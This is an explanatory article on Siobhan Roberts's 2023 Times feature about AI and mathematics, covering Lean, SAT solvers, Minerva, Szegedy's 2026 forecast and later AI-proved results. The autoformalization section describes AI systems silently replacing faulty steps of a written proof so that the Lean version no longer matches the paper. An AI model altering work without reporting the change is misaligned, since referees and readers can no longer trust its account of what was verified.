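# Siobhan Roberts's 2023 New York Times article "A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too"

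## What the article reported and whom it quoted

The New York Times published Siobhan Roberts's feature article "A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too" online on July 2, 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. Roberts, a science journalist, surveyed the computer programs that had begun to check proofs, search for mathematical objects and predict mathematical quantities. She quoted ten researchers on what these programs might do to their field and reported an eleventh's forecast that a machine would match the best human mathematicians by 2026.

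Siobhan Roberts is a Canadian writer whose books include biographies of the geometer Donald Coxeter and of John Horton Conway, the inventor of the Game of Life. She contributes regularly to the Times and has continued to write about A.I. and mathematics there. Her own list of her work includes "A.I.'s Latest Challenge: the Math Olympics" and "Hello, AlphaProof!", both from 2024. In 2026 she wrote "These Mathematicians Are Putting A.I. to the Test", for which she interviewed Tamara Kolda and three other mathematicians. That year she also wrote "As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution", which Simanaitis (2026) discussed ten days later in *Mathematics, A.I., and the Leiden Declaration Part 1*.

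The print edition ran the article on July 4, 2023, in the Science section, under the headline "A Complex Equation". A shortened version, *Who will tell Euclid?* (Roberts, 2023), appeared in India on July 17. It covers only the history, a workshop in Los Angeles and one kind of tool.

### From Euclid to machine learning

Roberts began with a seventeenth-century portrait in the Getty museum in Los Angeles that shows Euclid holding up pages of his *Elements* with grimy hands. The *Elements*, a Greek treatise on geometry, starts from definitions and builds one result on another, and it was the model for mathematical argument for two thousand years. The logician Jeremy Avigad told Roberts that readers complained that some of Euclid's "obvious" steps were less than obvious. By the twentieth century mathematicians wanted a more reliable basis than geometric intuition, and they developed formal systems,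 in which every statement is a string of symbols and fixed rules determine which strings may follow from which. A computer can apply these rules because applying them doesn't require understanding them.

Roberts next turned to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough to fill in any map so that no two neighboring regions match, a result known as the four-color theorem. The computer worked through too many cases to do by hand. It ran for 1,200 hours, according to the mathematician Michael Harris's essay *Knowledge Collapse* (Boston Review, June 2026).

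Roberts placed artificial intelligence next in this line. She attributed the forecast to Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist formerly at Google. She then turned to Akshay Venkatesh, a winner of the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), who wants his students to realize that their field is going to change a lot. The forecast is the boldest prediction in the article, and it appears in the first few paragraphs, well before any system that might support it.

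The article then moves to the University of California, Los Angeles, where the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) held the workshop *Machine Assisted Proofs* from February 13 to 17, 2023. The organizers wanted equal numbers of computer scientists and pure mathematicians to work out what the computer scientists' tools could do for pure mathematics. Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, was the lead organizer and posted a running account of the talks on Mastodon. Both he and Roberts noticed the "raise-hand robot", a box built by the institute's director that lifted its hand whenever a remote participant had a question. Tao told Roberts that it helps if robots are cute and nonthreatening.

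He also told her that mathematicians had begun to worry about AI only in the past couple of years, and that prominent people discussing it openly broke a kind of taboo. A detail in his posts supports this. The institute put videos of the talks online, but the organizers chose not to record the panel on the future of research, teaching and publishing, which included Venkatesh, Emily Riehl and Sophie Morel, so that the speakers would be candid. Tao reported only that the answers mixed pessimism and optimism.

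After describing the workshop, Roberts turned to the tools. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person or another program has written as code. The computer had a different job in 1976, when it worked through cases. Formalization means rewriting a definition, statement or proof in a language that a proof assistant can check, and autoformalization means having an AI system do the rewriting. Roberts gave the most space to Lean, an open-source proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft. She then covered SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all be met at once. Marijn Heule uses them on problems too large for people.

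The second half of the article turns to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules someone wrote. Machine learning usually uses a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that are tuned on examples until it predicts well. A language model, the basis of chatbots, is a neural network trained to continue text. Yuhuai "Tony" Wu, who had worked on language models for mathematics at Google, voiced the ambitious views in this part of the article.

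The article ends with worries, mainly from Harris and from Geordie Williamson, an Australian mathematician who had worked with the AI company DeepMind. Harris was concerned about the interests of the technology and defense industries. He had noticed that a speaker at a June 2023 workshop organized by the National Academies of Sciences came from Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the American military and intelligence agencies. The agenda in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) lists the speaker, Stella Biderman, under both Booz Allen Hamilton and EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. Her session was about the concentration of machine-learning capabilities and the open-source alternatives.

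### The people

| Person | Field | Employer in mid-2023 | Point in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Avigad | Logic | Carnegie Mellon University | Formalization gives mathematics a foundation, as Euclid tried to |
| Akshay Venkatesh | Number theory | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | The field will change; use the technology mindfully |
| Terence Tao | Analysis | University of California, Los Angeles | Open discussion of AI breaks a taboo |
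| Jordan Ellenberg | Number theory | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Ask what machines can do for us, not to us |
| Heather Macbeth | Geometry | Fordham University | Instant feedback from Lean gives students confidence |
| Emily Riehl | Category theory | Johns Hopkins University | Formalizing her own proofs deepened her grasp of them |
| Marijn Heule | Computer science | Carnegie Mellon University | Some problems are beyond people and need solvers |
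| Yuhuai "Tony" Wu | Computer science | Bay Area start-up, formerly Google | The goal is an automated mathematician |
| Michael Harris | Number theory | Columbia University | Industry and mathematics may want different things |
| Geordie Williamson | Representation theory | University of Sydney | A network can predict well and nobody know why |
| Christian Szegedy (paraphrased) | Computer science | Bay Area start-up, formerly Google | Machines will match the best mathematicians by 2026 |

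Wu, Szegedy and Heule built tools of the kind the article describes. Avigad's role was close to theirs. He directed a center for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon, funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson. Macbeth, Riehl and Williamson used such tools. Macbeth taught a course with every blackboard problem translated into Lean, Riehl had tried an experimental proof assistant on her own published work, and Williamson had applied neural networks to a question in his field.

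The remaining four spoke in the article as observers. Venkatesh was keen to talk about AI but was not interested in using it at the time. Roberts (2026) reports in *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* that by April 2026 Venkatesh had overseen the organization of two meetings at his institute between Google DeepMind and mathematicians. Harris was a critic, Ellenberg gave a general opinion in an informal conversation, and Tao appeared as the host. Tao's own posts suggest that he was still learning to use the tools. After de Moura's talk, he wrote that he had known Lean mainly as a proof assistant, and he was struck that it might also let very large groups collaborate, since Lean would check each contribution and nobody would need to trust the contributor.

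At least eight of the ten took part in the Los Angeles workshop, so Roberts drew mostly on people who had already chosen to spend a week on the subject. Several met again in June at the National Academies workshop, where Avigad spoke and which Ellenberg, Macbeth and Tao had helped plan as committee members. Roberts quoted none of the "vast majority of mathematicians" who, according to Harris, were still going about their routine in 2026. Harris also complains in that essay that the press relies on mathematical superstars commenting on the latest announcements from industry, but this article is a poor example of that. Only two of the ten had Fields Medals, only Wu worked for a company, and the longest stretch of the text is about free software.

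### Symbolic AI and machine learning

Proof assistants and SAT solvers belong to symbolic AI, which applies explicit logical rules. Roberts used the insiders' name for it, "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence". She built the article around the contrast between this older kind of AI, which is exact but laborious, and machine learning, which is good at finding patterns but poor at step-by-step reasoning.

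For example, to prove in a proof assistant that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The person then writes the two even numbers as 2k and 2m and their sum as 2(k + m), which fits the definition because k + m is a whole number. The program checks each step against the rules of arithmetic, and if it accepts the proof, the statement holds for every pair of even numbers. With a neural network, someone would instead supply thousands of sums labeled "even" or "odd", and training would adjust the network's numbers until its predictions were right. The network might almost never be wrong, but it would contain no proof, and nothing would guarantee its answers on numbers unlike those in its training.

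In a talk in Los Angeles, Andrej Bauer discussed the "invisible" parts of a mathematical statement, which mathematicians fill in for one another without noticing. A proof assistant may need these parts spelled out, and the labor of formalization goes into doing that. In another talk, Micaela Mayero described a project to formalize the core of mathematical analysis in Coq, another proof assistant. Tao's impression was that the project had reached roughly the level of a second-year graduate student.

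Marc Lackenby's talk was about the other approach. He had used a neural network to look for a link between two ways of measuring a knot, one of them geometric. He and his collaborators examined which inputs most affected the network's predictions, and this led them to a conjecture. It was false, with rare counterexamples that were missing from the training data, but it was close enough that people could find a corrected version and prove it. Humans did all the reasoning from the network's hint, which is roughly what Roberts's contrast between the two approaches would suggest.

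How to join the two was a prominent theme of the workshop, and Roberts wrote that if AI could manage both at once, "all bets would be off". Combining them could be powerful because a learned model can propose a proof and a proof assistant can reject it if any step fails. Mistakes waste computing time but don't get into the result, and the model can keep trying. The proof assistant cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. Harris raises this difficulty in his essay, and it applies to a human formalizer as much as to a machine.

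Roberts treated the combination as hypothetical, which was fair for research mathematics, but two speakers at the workshop described crude versions that already existed. Wu's talk covered language models that wrote informal proofs and a separate system that turned these into formal ones, with reasonable success on high-school problems. Jason Rute surveyed attempts to have AI find formal proofs directly, some of them inspired by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

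### The headline

Reporters seldom write their own headlines. The article's online title spread more widely than its other headline, "A Complex Equation," which would have annoyed nobody. On July 4, the science writer John Horgan took the online title literally in *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* (2023), writing, "Artificial intelligence is invading math!" He then imagined mathematics as a factory where robots do the heavy lifting and a few human technicians walk the floor.

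Some computer scientists found the article less alarming than its title. A post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Automating Mathematicians* (2023), called the title "ominous" but found nothing to be scared of right away, since the article focused on Lean and SAT solvers, and Lean served mainly to verify theorems that people had already proved. It did warn that journals might start to demand formal verification, which would make more work for mathematicians. On the blog of Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, *Independence Day 2046?* (2023) contrasted the neutral print title with the "blunt declaration" online. The 2026 forecast had led the two bloggers to expect portentous examples, but they found the text "mostly about proof assistants". Their own test for real alarm was whether an AI had devised a markedly new algorithmic idea, good enough for a paper at a theoretical computer science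 conference.

"Mostly" is a little strong. It describes the first half of the article well but leaves out Wu, Harris and Williamson, who take up most of the second. The complaint about proportion is still sound. A reader looking for the threat in the title would find one forecast, paraphrased and without its reasoning, and then a long account of programs that check what people write. Ellenberg contradicts the title when he says that the question is what machines can do for us. His remark appears directly beneath the title in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's press clipping of the article.

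Three years later Harris, one of the ten, cited the title as an example of the repeated public message that AI will master mathematics next on its way to artificial general intelligence. He did not discuss the article's text, which had included his own doubts. His example is unfair to the article, but it is probably about right as a description of what someone scrolling past would have taken away.

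The mismatch is worse in the Indian version. The line under its headline includes the words "The full story from Siobhan Roberts", but the text ends with Riehl's account of formalizing her proofs and leaves out solvers, machine learning, and the worries Harris and Williamson raised. Szegedy's forecast is still near the top, with even less to support it.

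## Proof assistants and solvers: machines that check and search

A theorem about adding zero is enough to show how Lean works and why its users sometimes lose patience with it. Lean defines addition on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. Someone who wants Lean to confirm that n + 0 = n can write one line:

```
example (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
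```

Everything before `:=` is the statement and everything after it is the proof. The proof here, `rfl` (short for "reflexivity"), instructs Lean to unfold the definitions on both sides and compare the results. The first rule makes both sides n, so Lean accepts the line.

If the user writes 0 + n = n with the same proof, Lean prints an error. Both rules depend on the second number, which is now n, and n could be 0 or one more than some other number. The unfolding stops there. The statement is still true, but the user has to prove it by induction, which means proving it for 0 and then showing that if it holds for k it also holds for k + 1:

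```
example (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

In the last line, `ih` stands for the assumption that 0 + k = k. The line regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1 and then replaces 0 + k with k. Lean accepts this proof.

Few mathematicians would bother to write that argument down. A research paper leaves out thousands of steps like it, and each one can produce an error when someone types the paper into Lean. These errors explain the nickname Roberts reported, "proof whiner". The error for 0 + n = n is the same one Lean would print for a false equation with the same proof, so the user has to work out whether the step is wrong or only unexplained.

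Commands such as `induction` help the user assemble a proof. Lean expands them into a complete derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the rules of logic. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes the kernel as the part people have to trust, and says other programs can check the same proofs independently. Users collect verified results in a shared library, Mathlib. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that the library now has over two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate degree.

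### Two theorems that Roberts did not name

Roberts mentioned two Lean successes without naming them. One was "an intriguing theorem about turning a sphere inside out". Stephen Smale proved in the late 1950s that a sphere can turn inside out without tearing or creasing, as long as the surface may pass through itself. Patrick Massot, Floris van Doorn and Oliver Nash formalized this in 2022 by verifying a much more general theorem of Mikhael Gromov and deriving Smale's from it. They wanted to see whether a proof assistant could handle a kind of geometry in which people usually argue from pictures, since nobody doubted Smale's result.

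The other, "a pivotal theorem in a scheme for unifying mathematical realms", is almost certainly the subject of the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, was developing a theory with Dustin Clausen that would let mathematicians apply algebra to problems of analysis, and much of it depended on one long and difficult proof. Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof, according to a presentation from the makers of Lean (2026), and in December 2020 he challenged the formalization community to check it. A team led by Johan Commelin finished verifying it in 2022 with only minor corrections, even though its members didn't fully understand the argument. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

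Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known advocates, later described on the Lean users' forum how long each part of the formalization took (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). He recalled that Scholze's text reduced the theorem to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects in under ten lines. The community formalized the proof of that statement, which was about eight pages long, in six months. Formalizing the initial reduction took more than a year because it relied on algebraic machinery that nobody had yet built in Lean.

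### Lean in the classroom and in research

Heather Macbeth thought the error messages from proof assistants could be useful to students. In her Lean course at Fordham in spring 2023, students handed in their homework in both Lean and prose. They knew immediately whether each step was right and when the proof was finished, which she told Roberts gave them confidence. Her notes became an online textbook, *The Mechanics of Proof*.

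The prose half of the homework matters because a student can get a proof past Lean by trying commands until one works, and then have no idea how to write it out. Massot, in *Teaching Mathematics Using Lean and Controlled Natural Language*, approaches the same problem differently, with a version of Lean whose code looks enough like ordinary mathematical English to copy onto paper. Macbeth's remark is only one teacher's impression of one class, but her method plausibly works, since students would otherwise usually wait a week for a grader.

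Emily Riehl deepened her grasp of her own published proofs using Rzk, an experimental proof assistant that Nikolai Kudasov wrote. The main theorem she formalized in it, with Kudasov and Jonathan Weinberger, was the Yoneda lemma for infinity-categories. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and an infinity-category also has arrows between the arrows, arrows between those, and so on without end. The Yoneda lemma is roughly the result that an object's relationships to all the other objects determine it completely. Riehl and Michael Shulman had published a proof in a logical language of their own, which treats infinity-categories as basic ingredients, so nobody has to construct them from sets. Kudasov designed Rzk for that language. In Lean, the three of them would have had to build a lot of groundwork first.

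By 2026 AI could write formal proofs, so a mathematician could have a proof certified without the effort that Riehl found instructive. Taylor, who has formalized several of his own papers with AI, still thinks careful formalization by a person gives "perhaps the deepest understanding of a given theorem". When he only wants to know quickly whether a theorem is correct, he lets AI formalize it.

### Heule's "brute reasoning"

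Marijn Heule calls what his SAT solvers do "brute reasoning": they either find an object that meets every condition or prove that none exists.

His best-known result concerns Pythagorean triples, sets of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. Is it possible to color every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color? The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. To put the question to a solver, let x₃ mean "3 is red", so that "not x₃" means "3 is blue", and do the same for the other numbers. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions:

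- x₃ or x₄ or x₅ (the three are not all blue)
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅ (the three are not all red)

Each further triple adds two more conditions. The list for the numbers up to 7,825 has 18,944. Trying every coloring is hopeless, since the number of colorings has more than 2,300 digits. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used one program to split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colors of some well-chosen numbers, and another to rule out each case by deriving a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

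They found that a valid coloring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 and that none exists for 1 to 7,825. Anyone with a computer can check the coloring in a second, but the proof that none exists for 1 to 7,825 is a file of almost 200 terabytes, which logs the deductions that eliminate every case. A separate program checked the log. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of all million cases, using a program that had itself been formally verified. This check confirmed the result, assuming the original list of conditions was right. The program that generated the list is 19 lines long, so a person can read it.

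A small part of the reason is easy to follow. In every valid coloring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one color and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. The reason every valid coloring must color those four numbers this way is hard to find in the 200-terabyte proof.

The newer result in Roberts's article is about an infinite grid of squares. Every square gets a whole number, and two squares with the same number c must be more than c steps apart, counting steps across and up or down. The problem, open since 2002, was to find the fewest different numbers needed. Earlier researchers had found a 72-by-72 pattern that uses 15 numbers and repeats forever. Subercaseaux and Heule (2023), in *The Packing Chromatic Number of the Infinite Square Grid is 15*, proved that 14 are too few by showing that they cannot fill a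 diamond-shaped patch that reaches 15 steps out from a central 6. The solver worked through just over five million cases.

Roberts gave the size of the file as 50 terabytes, but the paper gives 34 terabytes for the compressed proof and 122 for the uncompressed version. Such sizes depend heavily on the format. Compression reduced the 2016 proof to 14 terabytes, for example.

When the 2016 proof appeared, *Nature* asked whether such work really counts as mathematics, and Roberts repeated the question. Heule and colleagues gave some grounds for doubt in their own paper, writing that a solver's proof is, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information" and that they did not know whether a proof people could read exists. Heule replied to Roberts that solvers are needed for problems "beyond what humans can do".

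Intuition was unreliable in the squared-paper problem. Subercaseaux and Heule had guessed that putting 1s on alternate cells, like the black squares of a chessboard, would never increase how many numbers were needed. If true, this would have greatly reduced the computing required, but they disproved it by finding a patch that 14 numbers can fill only if the 1s depart from the pattern.

Heule's answer doesn't help someone who wants to know why the theorem is true. Sometimes people can extract a reason from a computer's proof afterward. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, recalls the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which an automated prover settled in 1996. That proof was short enough for a person to follow, and within a year a mathematician had simplified it into a seven-page journal article. Nobody can simplify a 200-terabyte proof this way unless a shorter argument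 exists, and for some problems there may not be one.

### Fortnow's wish and autoformalization

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who wrote *Automating Mathematicians* three days after the article appeared, wanted more than Lean's checking of known theorems. His complaint was fair, although Scholze's case shows that a published author can badly want a known theorem verified. Fortnow wished for an AI that could verify a proof written as it would be for a journal, or fill in the details of a sketch, but he didn't expect one soon.

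In September 2026 he returned to Lean in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* and wrote that nobody needs to write Lean code anymore, because AI can generate it. He also observed that some researchers had begun to use a Lean proof as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up for people to read.

Mathematicians' accounts support him. Armstrong (2026) wrote in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that autoformalizing research mathematics went from possible to easy in six months. Formalizing a 145-page paper of his took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of code. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, offers prompts for any paper under 150 pages that depends on nothing outside Mathlib.

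The largest test of this kind involved Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which, so dozens of agents could work in parallel. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

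Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He reports in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that it checks out. He thinks it shows mathematicians a great deal about what autoformalization can now do, but essentially nothing about the theorem, which they already believed. Fortnow's 2023 complaint therefore still applies to the most spectacular example, but no longer to Lean in general. AI systems now also write formal proofs of new results, including a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified as correct in November.

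Gaps in the library still hold up formalization, as they did in the Scholze project. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from advanced mathematics, each with a proof in ordinary prose and a formal statement that mathematicians had written and audited. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and intermediate results that the library lacked.

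Fortnow has most of what he wished for, but the AI may not verify the proof it was given. An AI that receives a written proof and returns a Lean proof of the same theorem may have taken a different route. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI can repair or replace the bad step without reporting the change, and Lean will accept the result. The theorem is then true even though the paper is still wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem still stands, but a referee could not use the Lean file to approve the paper's argument.

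Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because their theorem covers every possible text, including contrived ones, it gives little indication of how often a translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong. In practice, autoformalization does catch mistakes in prose. Skybrian, in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, reproduces Buzzard's account of a July 2026 workshop at which an AI tool was formalizing an exposition that other AI models had written for him. The tool produced an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, an error Buzzard had missed when he read the exposition.

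### The statement and what it means

People still have to check that a formal statement means what its author intended, and this can be surprisingly hard. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for example, Buzzard defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ is never cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts the definition without an error, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

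This slip would do no harm, since nobody could prove the false claim. A statement causes trouble when it is provable but weaker than the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said that the file proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

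How much work the check takes depends on the definitions. In July 2026 Buzzard refused to read an AI-written proof that the answer to a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry is no, and asked for it in Lean. He had the file four hours later and needed less than five minutes to check the statement, because it used only concepts that people had already vetted in Mathlib. The company Axiom has had an AI formalize the classification of finite simple groups, but that statement rests on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Anthropic's Fermat proof avoids this problem because a separate program confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib.

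Bugs in Lean are a smaller worry. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which gives a joke proof a few lines long. The proof exploited a function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. The bug was not in the kernel. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, that the compiler is correct, which would have warned anyone who looked. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

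Jeremy Avigad, who compared formalization to Euclid's project in Roberts's article, has become wary of the pace. In October 2026, he, Buzzard and five others published *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a response to calls to formalize all known mathematics as quickly as possible. They like the goal but wrote that the effort would probably do "lasting damage" if done badly.

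## Language models and the forecast of a machine mathematician by 2026

Minerva, the only language model in Roberts's article, was already a year old when she described it. In June 2022 a team at Google took PaLM, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further on research papers and mathematical web pages, keeping the formulas intact. In a sample problem from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), Minerva had to find where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 and passing through (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. It used the fact that parallel lines have the same slope, wrote the line as y − 10 = 4(x − 5), and set x to 0 to get −10. It had no calculator, and the only guidance in its prompt was four worked examples.

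On MATH, a collection of 12,000 middle- and high-school problems, PaLM had answered 8.8% correctly, and the extra training raised this to 33.6%. The team then had Minerva answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Voting works because correct attempts usually reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. It is much less useful for proofs, since two correct proofs of the same theorem may not share a single line.

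Minerva did worse on harder material, solving 30.8% of a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems even with voting. It added 18-digit numbers correctly only a little over a fifth of the time. The scoring was based only on the final answer. When the team read a sample of correct answers from a smaller version, they found faulty or incomplete reasoning in 8% of them, and in 30% at the hardest level. They found little sign that the model had memorized the problems, since changing the wording or the numbers made no clear difference to its accuracy.

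Roberts reported that Minerva did better than an average 16-year-old on high-school exams. She didn't name an exam, but it was probably the British GCSE. In *Minerva*, a post on the Lean users' forum, Wu (2022) wrote that the model scored 82% on GCSE mathematics, which about 700,000 16-year-olds take each year. Wu compared Minerva with an average only on a different exam, the Polish one at the end of secondary school, where it scored 65%. The average in the Minerva paper was 57%, from the previous year's exam.

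Wu told Roberts that he ultimately wanted an "automated mathematician", which could prove a theorem by itself. Minerva couldn't check its own answers, which Wu called a clear limitation in his post. Christian Szegedy, who worked with Wu at Google, had a more basic objection. "I really doubt that approach can scale up to complicated problems," he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Teach Computers Math, Researchers Merge AI Approaches* (2023), published the week of the Los Angeles workshop.

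### Szegedy's forecast

In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning "in the next decade", and argued that the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He modeled this approach on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of a game determine who won, so the program can learn from millions of attempts without a teacher. A proof assistant can similarly check whether a proof is correct, but it needs formal statements to work on, and people had formalized only a tiny part of known mathematics.

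Szegedy therefore wanted a system that would read ordinary mathematical writing, translate it into formal statements and try to prove them. A better prover could help with translation by filling larger gaps in written arguments, and a better translator would give the prover more to practice on. He also listed ways this could go wrong, such as the system accepting bad translations, training on them and producing worse ones.

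He expected the obvious method, translating text directly into formal code, to be brittle and unlikely to work. Three years later he, Wu and five colleagues tried it anyway with Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code. Given two examples, Codex correctly translated just under 30% of nearly 4,000 competition problem statements. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) ends with the hope that a feedback loop of this kind could reach human-level ability.

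Roberts wrote that in 2022 Szegedy moved his target from 2029 to 2026. She didn't give his reason, but the Codex result came out that year and may well have been part of it. Minerva's score on MATH also came out that year, and according to Wu, forecasters had not expected it until 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026), dates the change to 2024, but Roberts had already reported the new date in July 2023, so Szegedy was presumably repeating it.

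In a February 2024 exchange on X, according to 新智元, Szegedy discussed a bet with François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras. Szegedy's position was that a superhuman AI mathematician would exist before June 2026. The notes to a podcast interview with him, The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), give the date only as "by 2026". Neither account mentions stakes, a judge, a definition of "superhuman" or a settlement. The podcast came out on May 4, four weeks before the deadline. Its timeline moves directly from the bet to "What's missing", namely better verification and a much larger library of formal mathematics, so Szegedy was evidently not claiming to have won.

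In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write mathematics papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave Besiroglu odds of three to one and would judge the papers himself. Less than a year later, Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

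In *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, a 2021 post in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, Michael Harris complained that Szegedy's forecast was vague and asked which humans Szegedy meant. Most mathematicians are nowhere near the level of a Fields medalist, so a machine could be at "human level" and still be far below the best. Harris concluded that Szegedy must mean the medalists. Roberts describes the forecast more clearly, saying that the machine would be at least as good at solving problems as the best mathematicians.

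### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, sets six problems over two days, and each requires a written proof. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and Live Science points out that the computation took several days, while contestants get 4.5 hours per session. The main system, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean and learned from which ones passed Lean's checks, much as Szegedy had proposed.

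In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems within the time limit, enough for gold. An OpenAI model also reached gold. According to Scientific American, AI had failed "spectacularly" at this kind of problem until that year. People set the problems and graded the proofs, but nobody had to translate them, because both models worked in ordinary language. Szegedy's doubts about Minerva's approach were therefore too strong, at least for problems at this level.

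These problems had already been solved by people, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled an open one. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report that month.

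The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about formulas that move points, where each new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink space near a point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can always undo the move. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Its formulas meet the condition but send two different points to the same place.

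Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge, Fortune (2026) reports, so people chose the question and the model found the formulas, which anyone with a computer can check. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found them. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that the result showed that language models could "eventually" become the supermathematician Szegedy had predicted, implying that he didn't think they had done so by July.

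About a week later, OpenAI published ten more results, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It said each cost less than $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't report how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

The October release revealed more about the model's failures. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) puts the number attempted at about 4,000, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. People assembled the list and, for most problems, wrote a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

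Tao had anticipated this way of working in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), where he said that with the new tools "you can solve thousands of problems at once and start doing statistical studies". A success rate across 4,000 open problems is one such statistic, and no comparable figure exists for any human mathematician.

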